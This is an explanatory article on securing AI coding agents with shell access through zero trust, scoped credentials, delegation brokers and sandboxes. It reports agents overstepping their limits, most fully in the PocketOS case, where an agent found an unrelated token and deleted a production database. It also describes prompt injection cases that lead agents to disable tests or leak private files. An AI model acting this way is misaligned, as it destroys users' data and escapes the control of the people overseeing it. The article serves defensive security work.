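# Zero-trust boundaries and behavioural monitoring for AI agents with shell access

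## What a shell gives an agent, and what zero trust asks

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action, getting the result, and then choosing again. Agents that write software usually have shell access, so they can run operating-system commands and, through those commands, any program their account may run. An agent that makes a mistake or follows a planted instruction can then delete a database or leak a key. Zero trust is a network security principle that many security teams now want to apply to such agents. Under zero trust, where a request comes from is never a reason to trust it, and some component checks each request against current policy before allowing it. For an agent with a shell, the principle applies to the agent's identity and credentials, the files and network its processes can reach, and the commands it may run. Behavioural monitoring is a separate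 activity that involves continuously recording and judging what an agent does, whatever its permissions allow.

### One request, from the model to the operating system

Suppose a developer types "fix the failing test" into a coding agent on a laptop. The harness handles this request first. *Agent security in the enterprise* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the harness as the software layer that connects a model to its instructions, context, tools and execution environment. The harness sends the model the developer's request, standing instructions and a description of the available tools. The model can only return text, and in this case it returns a tool call, which is a structured request that names the shell tool and includes one argument, such as `pytest tests/test_parser.py`.

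Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, design their agent software so that the model proposes an action and the host program authorises and executes it. Depending on the agent, the host program may ask the developer, check a list of rules, or leave much of the decision to another model. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, does the last of these in a setting called auto mode. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reported that this setting would become the default for new sessions on most plans from 14 August.

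Once the harness allows the call, it starts a shell and passes it the command string. The shell splits the string into words, looks up a program called `pytest` and has the kernel start it. The new process runs under the developer's user ID, inherited through the harness and the shell. It also inherits environment variables, where developers often keep access keys. Pytest then loads the project's test files and executes the code in them. Whenever that code opens a file, it makes a system call, and the kernel checks the process's user ID against the file's permissions. That check doesn't depend on the failing test, so the code can read the developer's private SSH key as easily as the parser's source code. The harness returns the test output to the model, the model proposes an edit or another command, and the loop repeats.

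By default, a command runs with all the rights of the account that started the agent. OpenAI notes that a harness does not change this by itself, and that isolation has to come from the execution environment and the controls around it, such as a sandbox.

### Why a shell is hard to bound

A shop's help-desk agent might have two tools, one that looks up an order and one that refunds up to fifty dollars. The developer of those tools can list everything the agent might do with them, including the worst. A shell is a single tool, but each command it takes is a small program that can start Python, open a connection to another machine or rewrite the project's version history.

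The text of a command doesn't always show its effects. `make test` runs whatever the project's Makefile lists under that name, so its effects can change while the command stays the same. A command can also build a file name from variables or decode its real content from an encoded string. An agent can write a script in one step and run it by a short, harmless-looking name in the next. Giving a coding agent only narrow tools reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because an agent that is allowed to edit a test file and then run the tests can execute any code.

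The distinction is older than language models. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the findings of a panel that advised the US Air Force on computers shared by people with different security clearances. The panel judged that existing machines could safely run a system that only answered queries or processed fixed transactions, provided nobody used the machine for anything else. It saw no way to certify a machine on which users could write general programs. The panel's "malicious user" had legitimate access and could execute arbitrary programs. An agent with a shell has the same access and ability, whether or not it is malicious.

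### Planted instructions, honest errors and overreach

Among the causes of harm, prompt injection gets most of the attention. It happens when an agent reads a file, web page or tool output and the model treats some of the text as an instruction. In an OpenAI example similar to the failing test, a developer asks an agent to fix a parser bug, but the repository contains instructions to install an unapproved dependency and disable a security test, neither of which the developer wanted.

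An agent can cause harm by honest mistake, without any attacker. In a March 2026 post about auto mode, Anthropic describes an agent that misjudges how far an action reaches because it mistakes a shared resource for a test-only one, or someone else's branch for its own.

An agent can also understand the situation and still exceed its task. Anthropic calls the common form overeager behaviour, and gu-log (2026), a blog that summarised Anthropic's post, gives the examples of an agent that finds a credential and uses it, or deletes something because it was in the way. BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code's Auto Mode Actually Solve?* lists incidents that Anthropic itself has described: agents deleted remote Git branches, uploaded a GitHub token to a compute cluster and attempted migrations on a production database. These anecdotes don't show how often such things happen. Anthropic's post separately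 lists misaligned models, which pursue goals of their own. Anthropic wrote that it did not then see this in practice, but that statement was about its own models in the spring of 2026 and may not hold for later ones.

Anthropic argues that the defence is to block the action, whatever its cause. That is right for the last check before a command runs, but less helpful for choosing the other controls because, unlike an honest error, an injection comes from an attacker who can study a defence and try again. A confirmation prompt such as "This is the production database, continue?" may stop many errors but very few attackers.

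### The confused deputy

Prompt injection has a precursor in an incident Hardy describes in *The Confused Deputy*. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers in the 1970s, kept its Fortran compiler in a directory called SYSX. The compiler had permission to write files in that directory because it needed to record usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file, which was also in SYSX. The operating system let the compiler open the file because of that permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing data.

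According to Hardy, the compiler held authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who had started it, and had no way to specify which one it was using for a given write. The code had been correct until someone added the licence. To patch this, Tymshare added a system call that let a program switch between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two, and the rule for opening a file eventually contained fourteen "ands" and "ors". Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry the right to use it. The compiler would then write debugging output only through a reference that the user had given it.

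In a shell, by contrast, anyone who can get a path into a command can use it to reach whatever the account may open. At Tymshare the user could pass the compiler little more than a file name, whereas a stranger who files a bug report can pass an agent a whole plan in plain English. Jin and colleagues list prompt injection and the confused deputy as separate threats, and define the latter as the use of a legitimate capability for an unintended principal or purpose. On that definition, injection is one way to confuse the deputy, and an ambiguous request might be another. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) predicts that agents will multiply such deputies "at superhuman rates". Semgrep sells security tools and the rate is a guess, but agents with shell access do fit the pattern. Hardy also observed that anyone who runs a program gives it their authority, which is how Trojan horses work.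 So every package that the agent installs and runs gets the developer's rights as well.

### Zero trust in the NIST standard

Corporate networks had a similar problem with insiders. Organisations checked people and devices at the edge of the network, and an attacker who got past the edge could move from machine to machine. Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), in *Zero Trust Architecture*, wrote the reference text on the alternative for NIST, the US standards institute, which published it as SP 800-207. They trace the idea to the Jericho Forum, a group that in 2004 publicised the case against relying on network location, and credit the name to John Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester. The aim, in their definition, is "accurate, least privilege per-request access decisions" on a network that the organisation treats as already compromised. Least privilege means only the rights that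 the present task needs. Seven tenets spell this out:

1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource.
2. The organisation secures all communication, and a place on the internal network earns no trust.
3. It grants access to a resource for one session, with the least privilege that the task needs. Access to one resource does not bring access to another.
4. A dynamic policy decides, using the observable state of the client identity, the application and the requesting device, and possibly behaviour and surroundings.
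5. The organisation monitors the integrity and security posture of all its assets.
6. It authenticates and authorises strictly before it allows access, and keeps re-evaluating while the work goes on.
7. It collects as much information as possible about its assets, network and communications, and uses it to improve its security.

A policy decision point and a policy enforcement point put the tenets into practice. The decision point has an engine that grants or refuses access and logs the result, and an administrator component that opens or closes the path and issues any credential for the session. The enforcement point sits between the requester and the resource, where it allows, monitors and ends the connection. Everything past the enforcement point is an "implicit trust zone". Rose and colleagues compare it to an airport boarding area, where all passengers have cleared security and are treated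 as screened. Because a checkpoint can't apply further policy to traffic that has passed it, they want the zone to be as small as possible and the checkpoints to be close to the resources.

The agent on the laptop works inside a very large implicit trust zone, because the last check was the developer's login and the agent can now reach every file and credential that the account can use. NIST acknowledges that even in a well-built system, an attacker with the valid credentials of someone in human resources may still get into the employee database. An agent acting on a planted instruction is in much the same position, since its credentials are real and its requests come from the expected machine.

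Section 5.7 of the 2020 standard covers "non-person entities", including software agents and artificial intelligence. Rose and colleagues call it an open issue how these should authenticate themselves. They consider false positives and false negatives the biggest risk of automated policy enforcement. They also describe an attacker who induces the software to perform a task that the attacker has no right to perform, which is the confused deputy problem again. They add that a software agent may need only an API key where a person needs several authentication factors, and that someone could steal the agent's credentials and impersonate it.

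Section 5.7 of the standard covers only software that helps administer the security system. *Cómo desplegar Zero Trust para Agentes IA en Cloudflare (2)*, a post on the Spanish security blog El lado del mal, applies the section's warnings to AI agents in general. It concludes that something outside the agent must verify the agent's identity, since the model cannot protect that identity itself. This reading goes slightly beyond section 5.7 but is consistent with the standard as a whole, because the standard's introduction counts applications and other non-human entities among the subjects that request access.

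### An older and stricter requirement

NIST describes where a check should stand. How good the check must be is a question that Anderson's panel had taken up half a century earlier, with the concept of a reference monitor. Every reference by any program to any other program, file or device goes through one mechanism, which compares it with a list of authorised references. One can picture the list as a table, with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and rights such as "read" or "write" in the cells. The mechanism has to meet three requirements:

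- it must be tamper-proof;
- the system must always invoke it;
- it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The panel tried this on the Honeywell 635 computer with the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined a user's program to its own area of memory, but it suspended the check whenever the operating system acted on the program's behalf, so the system did not always invoke the mechanism. Treating the operating system as the mechanism did not help, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify.

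A check inside an agent's harness has trouble meeting the same two requirements. The harness can stop a tool call, but the programs that a command starts make their system calls to the kernel without going through the harness. If the check is itself a language model, nobody can analyse it completely. It may still catch many bad commands and be worth having, but the kind of assurance the panel wanted has to come from smaller mechanisms lower in the system.

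Anderson was also sceptical of testing a system by attacking it. Hired intruders can reveal particular flaws, but if they find none, the system's security is still unknown. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* describes what looks like a recent example. No prompt injection succeeded in a commissioned test of 72 scenarios, each run ten times, but one researcher's attack chain worked in three of five runs.

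### Impossible, or only tedious

Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026), a guide for companies announced on 27 May, applies the principle to agents. It covers the threats to agents, three tiers of controls for organisations of different maturity, and an eight-phase plan for implementing them. According to BestHub's *Anthropic's "Zero Trust for AI Agents" Ebook*, the guide builds on SP 800-207 and guidelines from the US National Security Agency. Anthropic concedes at the outset that traditional access controls will not prevent agents from misusing legitimate permissions.

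Readers of Anthropic's guide have picked up its test for any control, which is whether it makes an attack impossible or just tedious. Rate limits, unusual port numbers and codes sent by text message only add friction. *Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Sets the Right Test* restates the guide's argument that friction fails against an adversary with unlimited patience and almost no cost per attempt. Credentials tied to a piece of hardware, tokens that expire, cryptographic identity and network paths that do not exist all pass. The essay also argues that the guide's own baseline credential, a bearer token that works for whoever presents it, fails the test. The same objection could extend to expiring tokens, since expiry limits how long a thief can profit but does not make theft impossible. The test works better when applied to a particular attack than as a way of sorting controls into good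 and bad.

*Zero Trust, Zero Citations*, a sharp review of the guide by a long-time writer on zero trust, supports the question but disputes the premise. Attackers who use AI agents pay for the tokens their models process, so even they have budgets. A thousand times as many similar attempts use a thousand times as many tokens. Sprinto, a compliance vendor that summarised the guide, makes the strongest opposing claim, that ten thousand attempts cost an AI-assisted attacker little more than ten, but this can't be literally true for anyone who pays by the token.

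Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and costs *c*. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the average cost of a success is *c*/*p*. If *p* is 1%, ten attempts give about a 10% chance of success, and ten thousand make it all but certain. At a hypothetical ten cents per attempt, the average success costs ten dollars. Friction that makes each attempt ten times less likely to work raises that to a hundred dollars, which would deter a prankster but hardly anyone who wants a company's production database. The reviewer is right that friction raises an attacker's costs, but it deters only when those costs exceed the value of the target, so only a control that reduces *p* to zero works regardless of that value.

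The objection is even weaker for prompt injection, because the attacker writes the text once and leaves it in a public repository, and the victims pay for the tokens when their agents read it. The attacker may want to test the text on a private copy of the agent first, which costs something, but the eventual victims can't observe the testing.

Against a live system, though, attempts are not independent, because a failed one can expose the attacker. Suppose one attempt in a thousand succeeds and one failure in a hundred gets the attacker locked out. The attacker then succeeds before the lockout only about 9% of the time, whereas with unlimited attempts success would be certain. A rate limit that looks useless alone can give monitoring time to detect the attacker. None of this reasoning applies to honest errors, which are not repeated attempts to get through. *Zero Trust, Zero Citations* concedes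 that the premise is "probably true enough" for now, and for injection that seems about right.

### Whether zero trust is enough for agents

In Help Net Security's *Zero trust AI agents demand a different kind of security*, Chris Webber of Teleport, a company that sells access control for infrastructure, argues that zero-trust principles need extending. He says that verification at discrete moments is not enough for an agent that acts continuously, and that the agent's runtime should enforce its limits throughout. He would apply least privilege to groups of agents, because actions that are each authorised for a single agent can be destructive together. He would also extend "assume breach" to drift, in which an agent departs from its stated objective, either because of an attack or because its context gradually shifts without one. Teleport sells runtimes and monitoring for these purposes,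 so his argument deserves checking, though not dismissal on that ground alone.

Others agree with him. Rosenquist, in *Anthropic AI Security Framework is a Start but Fails to Deliver*, complains that Anthropic's guide applies methods meant for slower and more predictable systems. IDS Alliance's *Enforcing Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Framework* argues that identity and access controls do not govern an agent's behaviour while it is running. By contrast, Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) applies established zero trust principles to agents and expects security teams to work with existing tools. *Zero Trust, Zero Citations* also sees no need to rewrite those principles. It treats "least agency", a proposal from the security foundation OWASP to constrain what an agent can do once it has access, as least privilege taken one step further.

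Reading the standard resolves part of the disagreement. Its tenets extend verification beyond login. Tenet 4 lets policy take account of "measured deviations from observed usage patterns", and tenet 6 calls for continual monitoring, with fresh authorisation when someone requests a new resource or behaves anomalously. Webber's complaint about isolated checkpoints applies better to many products than to the standard by Rose and colleagues.

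His points about groups and drift are stronger. The tenets refer to a subject, a device and a resource, but include no attribute for the combined effect of many agents, or for whether a permitted action belongs to the task in hand. OpenAI gives an example of the second gap. An agent that processes invoices finds that the subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that the work can continue. The vendor and the amount may both be within policy, but nobody asked the agent to enter into a contract. Tenet 4 leaves its list of attributes open, so an organisation could add "within the task" without abandoning any part of zero trust. It would then need a component to determine whether a given shell command is within the task, and SP 800-207 does not supply one.

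## Identity, credentials and permissions

An organisation can limit the damage from a wrong shell command by restricting the agent's rights, even if it can't tell whether each command belongs to the task. Those rights depend on whose identity the agent uses when it contacts a service and which credentials (passwords, keys and tokens) it can access from its shell.

### Whose identity the agent uses

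The easiest approach is to let the agent use its user's login, as the coding agent on the laptop does. The agent can then do whatever the user can, and every action is logged under the user's name. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* points out that such a log may show that an employee's account opened a system, but not whether the employee or an agent did it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post of August 2026, classes this as credential sharing, which security staff have warned against since passwords were first used. The uncertainty about who acted matters most in areas such as finance and health care, where an organisation may have to prove who carried out a transaction.

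An agent can instead have its own identity, with permissions for one job. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, recommends this for an agent that sorts support tickets. The agent works across all customers' tickets and belongs to no single employee, so it gets read access to the queue and write access only to routing and labels. This arrangement becomes risky when people with different rights can send the agent requests, because they can all use its access. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes company security tests in which several agents held individual users' credentials but answered any authorised user of the internal network. The testers often managed to extract the credentials and use them elsewhere.

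Thakker proposes that an agent working on one person's behalf keep its own identity and attach the person's to each request. The service then allows only what both may do, and the log records both identities. Suppose the agent may read every repository and propose changes, while a contractor may read two repositories, propose changes to them and merge those changes. When working for the contractor, the agent can read those two repositories and propose changes to them. It can't merge changes, because it lacks that right itself, or open a third repository, because the contractor lacks access. If *A* is the set of the agent's rights and *U* the user's, the agent has *U* when it uses the person's login, *A* when it uses only its own identity, and *A* ∩ *U* when it uses both. Hardy's compiler could use either of its authorities for any write, which is closer to *A* ∪ *U*.

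Services need some way to check both names. For companies, NIST points to the existing standards SPIFFE, which gives a running program a cryptographic identity, and OAuth 2.0, which lets a user delegate limited access to a program. Neither controls access to local files on the laptop, where the kernel checks permissions against one user ID and does not use tokens. For those files, the agent needs its own operating-system account or a sandbox.

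A log that names both the agent and the user it acted for doesn't show whether the user wanted the action or a planted instruction caused it. Zuplo's *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents* quotes an example from a guide that six national cyber agencies published in May 2026. In the example, an attacker tricks an over-privileged agent into acting under a trusted identity, and the resulting logs "appear legitimate and delay detection".

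### An agent that changes cloud infrastructure

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to enlarge a database server. The company describes its servers in text files, and a tool such as Terraform compares the files with what is running and makes the differences real. The agent carries the engineer's identity alongside its own, and the work goes like this:

1. The agent edits the file on its own branch.
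2. It runs the tool in planning mode, which lists what the tool would create, alter or destroy. For this the agent needs to read the current state of the infrastructure, but not to change it.
3. It opens a change request with the plan attached.
4. Another engineer reviews the request, and the company's deployment pipeline applies it with a credential that the agent never holds.

Thakker recommends separate permissions for proposing and applying changes, with the agent's changes going through the same review and pipeline as a human's. This lets a reviewer catch unexpected effects in the plan. For example, changing some settings makes the tool destroy a resource and build a new one, and a reviewer who sees "destroy" next to the production database can stop the change before it is applied. The engineer may have the right to apply changes in an emergency, but the agent can't use that right on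 the engineer's behalf, because it is limited to permissions they both have.

This can fail in two ways. A Terraform configuration can name outside programs that run during the plan, so the planning step should have only read access. More commonly, the engineer's emergency credential sits in a file on the same laptop, and an agent with a shell can use it to skip the pipeline and call the cloud provider directly.

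### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company's founder, Crane, describes how a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database and the backups attached to it. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry dates the deletion to 24 April 2026.

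According to gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026), the agent was working in staging, the company's test environment, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the hosting provider. It had no permission to delete volumes, so it searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane's team had created that token to add and remove custom domains, and he says they did not know it could also delete production volumes.

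In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the agent sent one authenticated request, which Railway's API carried out as it would have for a deployment script. The token was long-lived and had account scope, the broadest that Railway offers. Narrower scopes existed, but Abdelwahab concedes that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* goes further, reporting from a first-hand attempt that the steps for creating a project token never offered a chance to limit its scope.

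A narrower token would have helped the team only if it also limited which operations it allowed. Abdelwahab lists account, workspace and project tokens, and a project token can be restricted to a single environment. All of these limit where a token works, but a token for managing production domains has to work in production.

| Scope of the token | Would Railway have refused the deletion? |
|---|---|
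| The whole account (the token that the agent found) | No |
| One workspace | Only if the production database was in another workspace |
| One project | Only if the production database was in another project |
| One environment | Only if the token was for an environment other than production |
| Domain operations only | Yes, in any environment |

Railway offers per-operation permissions through OAuth, though Abdelwahab describes that option as meant for third-party apps acting for a user. The agent's lack of permission made no difference once it had the other token, because a bearer token works for whoever presents it.

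Crane first reported that the newest backup he could recover was three months old. Railway then restored the data, apparently in full according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). The provider had kept disaster backups at another site. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026), a summary of advice from the SANS Institute and Amazon's cloud division, also recommends keeping unalterable backups in storage that the agent's credentials can't reach. Unlike a narrower token, such backups help even when the agent is meant to have permission to delete. Railway has since extended its dashboard's 48-hour deletion delay to deletions made through its programming interface.

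### Short-lived credentials and the credential proxy

The PocketOS token had two further faults: it didn't expire soon, and the agent could read it. Each has its own remedy.

A short-lived credential stops working after minutes or hours. If a token leaks at a random moment in its life, the thief has on average half of that life left to use it, which is six months for a one-year token and five minutes for a ten-minute one. A short lifetime therefore helps a lot against a thief who finds an old key in a log file, but it does little against an agent that uses a live token as soon as it finds one, since the PocketOS deletion took a single request. Thakker warns that an agent with a refresh token in its environment in effect still has a long-lived secret, because a program can exchange refresh tokens for new access tokens.

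Secrets are hard to hide from an agent with shell access. The agent can print environment variables by running `env`, so storing keys there instead of on disk doesn't protect them, though it is reasonable when only the developer's own code runs in that environment. NVIDIA's testers also found tokens in Git repositories, shell histories and configuration files. When network controls stopped the testers from sending secrets out directly, they could often persuade the agent to reveal the secrets in the chat.

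A credential proxy is a separate program between the agent and the service, and the agent never receives the secret. Suppose the agent wants to read the log of a failed build:

1. The agent sends its request to the proxy with no credential for the build service.
2. The proxy verifies which agent is asking, for example by a certificate tied to the agent's container.
3. The proxy checks that this agent may read this log, and asks a token service for a token that permits only that and soon expires.
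4. The proxy attaches the token and forwards the request.
5. The build service checks the token and returns the log, which the proxy passes back without the token.

Expiry limits how long a leaked credential stays useful, while the proxy keeps the agent from leaking credentials at all. The proxy can't obtain a narrow token for services that accept only a permanent key, but it can still keep that key away from the agent.

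If an agent must hold a token itself, a company can bind the token to a private key with a standard such as DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession). The program signs each request with the private key, and the token identifies the matching public key, so a copied token is useless without the private key. This stops a thief on another machine as long as the private key stays on the original one, but it doesn't stop the agent itself, because its requests come from that original machine.

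None of these measures stops a hijacked agent from misusing access it properly has. Suppose an agent may read a private repository and post comments on public bug reports, and it follows a planted instruction to paste a private file into a comment. The proxy verifies the agent, obtains a fresh token with the right scope and forwards the comment. Every check passes because the agent is allowed both to read the file and to post comments.

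A careless proxy makes things worse. Thakker calls a proxy that attaches credentials to any request a confused deputy in waiting. At PocketOS, such a proxy would have hidden the account token from the agent but still attached it to the deletion request. He also lists three other mistakes: forwarding the caller's own token, which gives every service along the way a chance to steal it; using a single shared credential, which makes all agents look alike in the logs; and keeping the vault on the agent's own machine, which only moves the secret to another place on that machine.

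### When an agent delegates to another

Agents often hand part of a task to other agents, and it is easy to pass on the same credential. Etay Maor of the security vendor Cato Networks argues in SC Media that a sub-agent should not inherit all the privileges of the agent that created it. For example, a developer might give an agent one hour of access to read and change a repository and to read its build logs. The agent then starts a sub-agent to summarise the logs and gives it only read access to them, for ten minutes. If a log contains a planted instruction, the sub-agent may write a false summary, but it can't change the code.

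The general rule is that each agent's rights must be a subset of those of the agent before it, so no agent in the chain, however long, can exceed what the person at the start granted.

Cryptography can enforce the rule. A macaroon is a token that lets any holder add restrictions but lets nobody remove them. It relies on HMAC, a checksum that only someone with the key can compute. The issuer has a secret key *K* and signs the token's identifier, giving *s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier). To add the restriction "read only", the holder computes *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "read only") and passes on the token with *s*₁ in place of *s*₀. The service knows *K*, so it can repeat both steps and compare the result. A sub-agent that receives *s*₁ can add another restriction in the same way, but it can't remove "read only" because that would require *s*₀, which nobody can compute from *s*₁.

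The scheme assumes that the sub-agent can't read the parent's token. If both run under the same account on one laptop and the token is in a file, a sub-agent with a shell can read it.

### *Delegation Without Trust*

In *Delegation Without Trust* (31 August 2026), Dantuluri and Sundi tested how far such measures confine a hijacked agent. They assume that an attacker controls everything the model outputs, and call a system well governed only if the agent still can't exceed the authority delegated to it. They consider four attacks: using an agent's legitimate authority for the attacker's purpose, stealing a token and replaying it from elsewhere, gaining rights beyond the task, and compromising a sub-agent that holds too many rights.

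For comparison, they built a simple agent system that follows what they regard as common practice. It passes one broad bearer token unchanged to every sub-agent and tool, and lets the model decide whether an action is allowed. All four attacks succeeded against it. They then examined three popular frameworks for building agents, running LangGraph with a scripted agent in place of a model and inspecting the code of CrewAI and AutoGen. None of the three confined an agent by default, and none is presented as an authorisation system. The authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, are somewhat better as written because they tie each token to one server, but they don't narrow rights from agent to agent.

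Deployed servers may be less secure than the specification. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 live servers that use the protocol. More than 40% offered tools with no authentication, and all 119 OAuth servers Zhou's team tested had at least one authentication flaw.

Their remedy is a broker of about 160 lines of Python, which every tool call must pass through. At each delegation it issues a new token that is narrower than the old one, expires soon and works only for the receiving agent. It decides by checking signatures and restrictions, without asking a model. The results were:

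- the broker blocked all four attacks, along with 11 attacks on its own design;
- it accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens;
- in 2,000 random scenarios, a compromised sub-agent could reach 1.5 actions on average, against all 8,100 with a shared bearer token;
- a decision took about 2.6 microseconds, which is negligible beside a call to a model.

These numbers are less impressive than they look. The 200,000 failed forgeries mostly show that the code checks the signature, since random forgeries hardly ever get past a sound one. The 1.5 is just the average size of the sub-tasks in the scenarios, because the broker allows exactly the delegated sub-task. The claim to have blocked misuse of legitimate authority applies only to requests outside the delegated task, because the broker would allow a harmful request within it. In a further test, an attacker who could present the victim's identity could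 use the stolen token, as expected.

For shell access, the biggest gap is in how the broker defines an action. It treats each action as a pair, a tool and a resource, and Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge that a real system must translate tool calls into such pairs faithfully. If one of the pairs is "run a command in this container", a sub-agent permitted only that action can do everything the container's account can do. Dantuluri and Sundi tested the broker without a live model and have not yet built it into any of the frameworks.

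Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells LLM Shield, a product they say follows the same principles. They tested the small broker, not LLM Shield, and have not released the broker's code, so nobody else can rerun the tests. The case for narrowing rights at each delegation follows from the subset rule and doesn't depend on their results.

### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST's current project began in February 2026, when Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* how existing identity standards could apply to agents. The August blog post drew on the more than 600 responses. In September, NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse.

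The most specific result so far is the list of ten design principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published on 27 October. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles treat every agent as an accountable identity, distinct from the people it works for but traceable to whoever launched it. Access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and the agent should not be able to alter the record of its actions. Stopping a confused deputy requires several of these principles together, including delegation, least privilege and access decisions that don't depend on a model's judgement. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) would also give each agent a distinct identity, and would extend companies' existing identity systems instead of replacing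 them.

NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't yet fully meet every principle. Standards for narrowing rights along a chain of agents, for example, are still developing. In its August post, NIST mentioned Transaction Tokens, a specification that would carry the details of an authorisation from one agent to the next so that rights narrow along the way. Dantuluri and Sundi found no standard profile for issuing a narrower, short-lived token at each step, tied to the receiving agent and enforced by a check outside the model.

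The project is still at an early stage. The NIST centre in charge, the NCCoE, invites comments on a rolling basis through its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI. The centre plans demonstrations using commercial products, followed by a practice guide with worked implementations.

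## Isolating files, processes and the network

Tokens don't control access to files on the developer's own machine, but a sandbox can give a command less access than the account has. The operating system applies these limits to the command and every program the command starts.

### What a sandbox does to a command

Suppose the coding agent runs `pytest` on Linux again, this time in a sandbox. Before the shell starts, the harness uses a helper program such as bubblewrap to restrict access to files, system calls and the network.

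For files, bubblewrap gives the process its own view of the disk, in which some directories are writable, some are read-only and some are missing. Landlock, a security feature of the Linux kernel, similarly limits the process's file access to a list of permitted paths. If a test then tries to change the developer's `.bashrc`, the kernel blocks the change, even though the developer's account owns the file. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, OpenShell, the company's sandbox for agents, needs the version of Landlock introduced in Linux 6.2, which also prevents a program from emptying a file it isn't allowed to write to.

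Another kernel feature, seccomp, checks each system call against a filter and refuses those the filter forbids. A test suite has to open files and start processes, but it doesn't need to mount a disk or read another program's memory. OpenShell blocks both of these kinds of call because they can help a program escape from a container or spy on other programs.

Claude Code runs the command in a network namespace, a private set of network connections. This namespace has no direct connection to the outside, so all traffic has to go through a proxy.

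The kernel enforces these limits even on system calls that never pass through a check in the harness. If someone changes the Makefile behind `make test`, the new commands run under the same limits as the old ones. The Linux kernel is far too big to verify, though, so a sandbox built on it fails Anderson's requirement that people be able to analyse the mechanism completely.

### Sandboxes, containers, gVisor and small virtual machines

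One way to deal with the kernel's size is to let the agent reach less of it. Anthropic's guide to secure deployment compares four ways of isolating an agent, which differ mainly in how much they share with the host machine.

| Method | Shared with the host | What a failure exposes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox, such as bubblewrap | The kernel, and all files that the rules leave visible | A loose rule exposes the files it covers; a kernel flaw can expose the whole host | Little delay, and no system image to build |
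| Container | The kernel, though files, processes and network look separate | A kernel flaw can expose the host and its other containers | Building and starting an image |
| Container with gVisor | A small part of the kernel, behind gVisor's own version | A flaw in gVisor gives limited access to the real kernel | Slower system calls |
| Small virtual machine, such as Firecracker | The hardware and the hypervisor, the program that runs the machine | A hypervisor flaw can expose the host | A separate kernel to start; Firecracker needs under 125 milliseconds and less than 5 MiB of extra memory |

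gVisor is a user-space kernel, an ordinary program that intercepts a container's system calls and answers most of them itself. A malicious program has to exploit gVisor first and even then has little access to the real kernel. A virtual machine runs a whole kernel of its own, so a flaw in that kernel doesn't directly compromise the host. Anthropic cautions that virtual machines aren't automatically safer than gVisor, because their security rests on the hypervisor and on the code that imitates hardware devices. Firecracker leaves out most of those devices to give an attacker less to work with.

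None of the four protects what the agent is supposed to work on. If a virtual machine has write access to the project folder, the agent inside it can delete the project. A stronger kernel boundary would not have helped PocketOS either, because its agent deleted the database with a web request to the hosting provider.

Anthropic uses three of these methods in its own products, and *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) explains the choices. Code that Claude runs for the claude.ai chat service goes into a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, with a file system that lasts for one session. Claude Code runs in an operating-system sandbox on the developer's machine, because Anthropic assumes that a developer can read a shell command and judge exceptions. Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, runs commands in a full virtual machine. Its typical user can't be expected to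 know what `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;` does, so the boundary can't depend on the user's judgement. The virtual machine can access only the folders that the user selects, and the user can make a folder read-only or allow changes but no deletions.

The virtual machine had drawbacks beyond start-up time. At first the whole agent ran inside it, so Cowork was unusable if the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent's loop out and left only code execution inside. Companies then asked why their endpoint security software couldn't monitor what Claude was doing. It couldn't because the virtual machine appears on the host as one opaque process. Administrators can collect event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this doesn't replace live monitoring. An organisation that wants both strong isolation and behavioural monitoring therefore has to place sensors inside the boundary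 or at its exits.

### Defaults in Claude Code, Codex and OpenShell

The makers' documents show large differences in what an agent can do by default. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* sets out the limits on the company's coding agent, Codex. NVIDIA's *OpenShell* describes the OpenShell agent runtime as open-source software in which Claude Code and Codex run unmodified.

| | Claude Code | Codex on a laptop | OpenShell |
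|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on by default | No | Yes | Yes |
| Commands can read | The whole computer, except denied paths | Files, except paths that a profile denies | Listed paths only |
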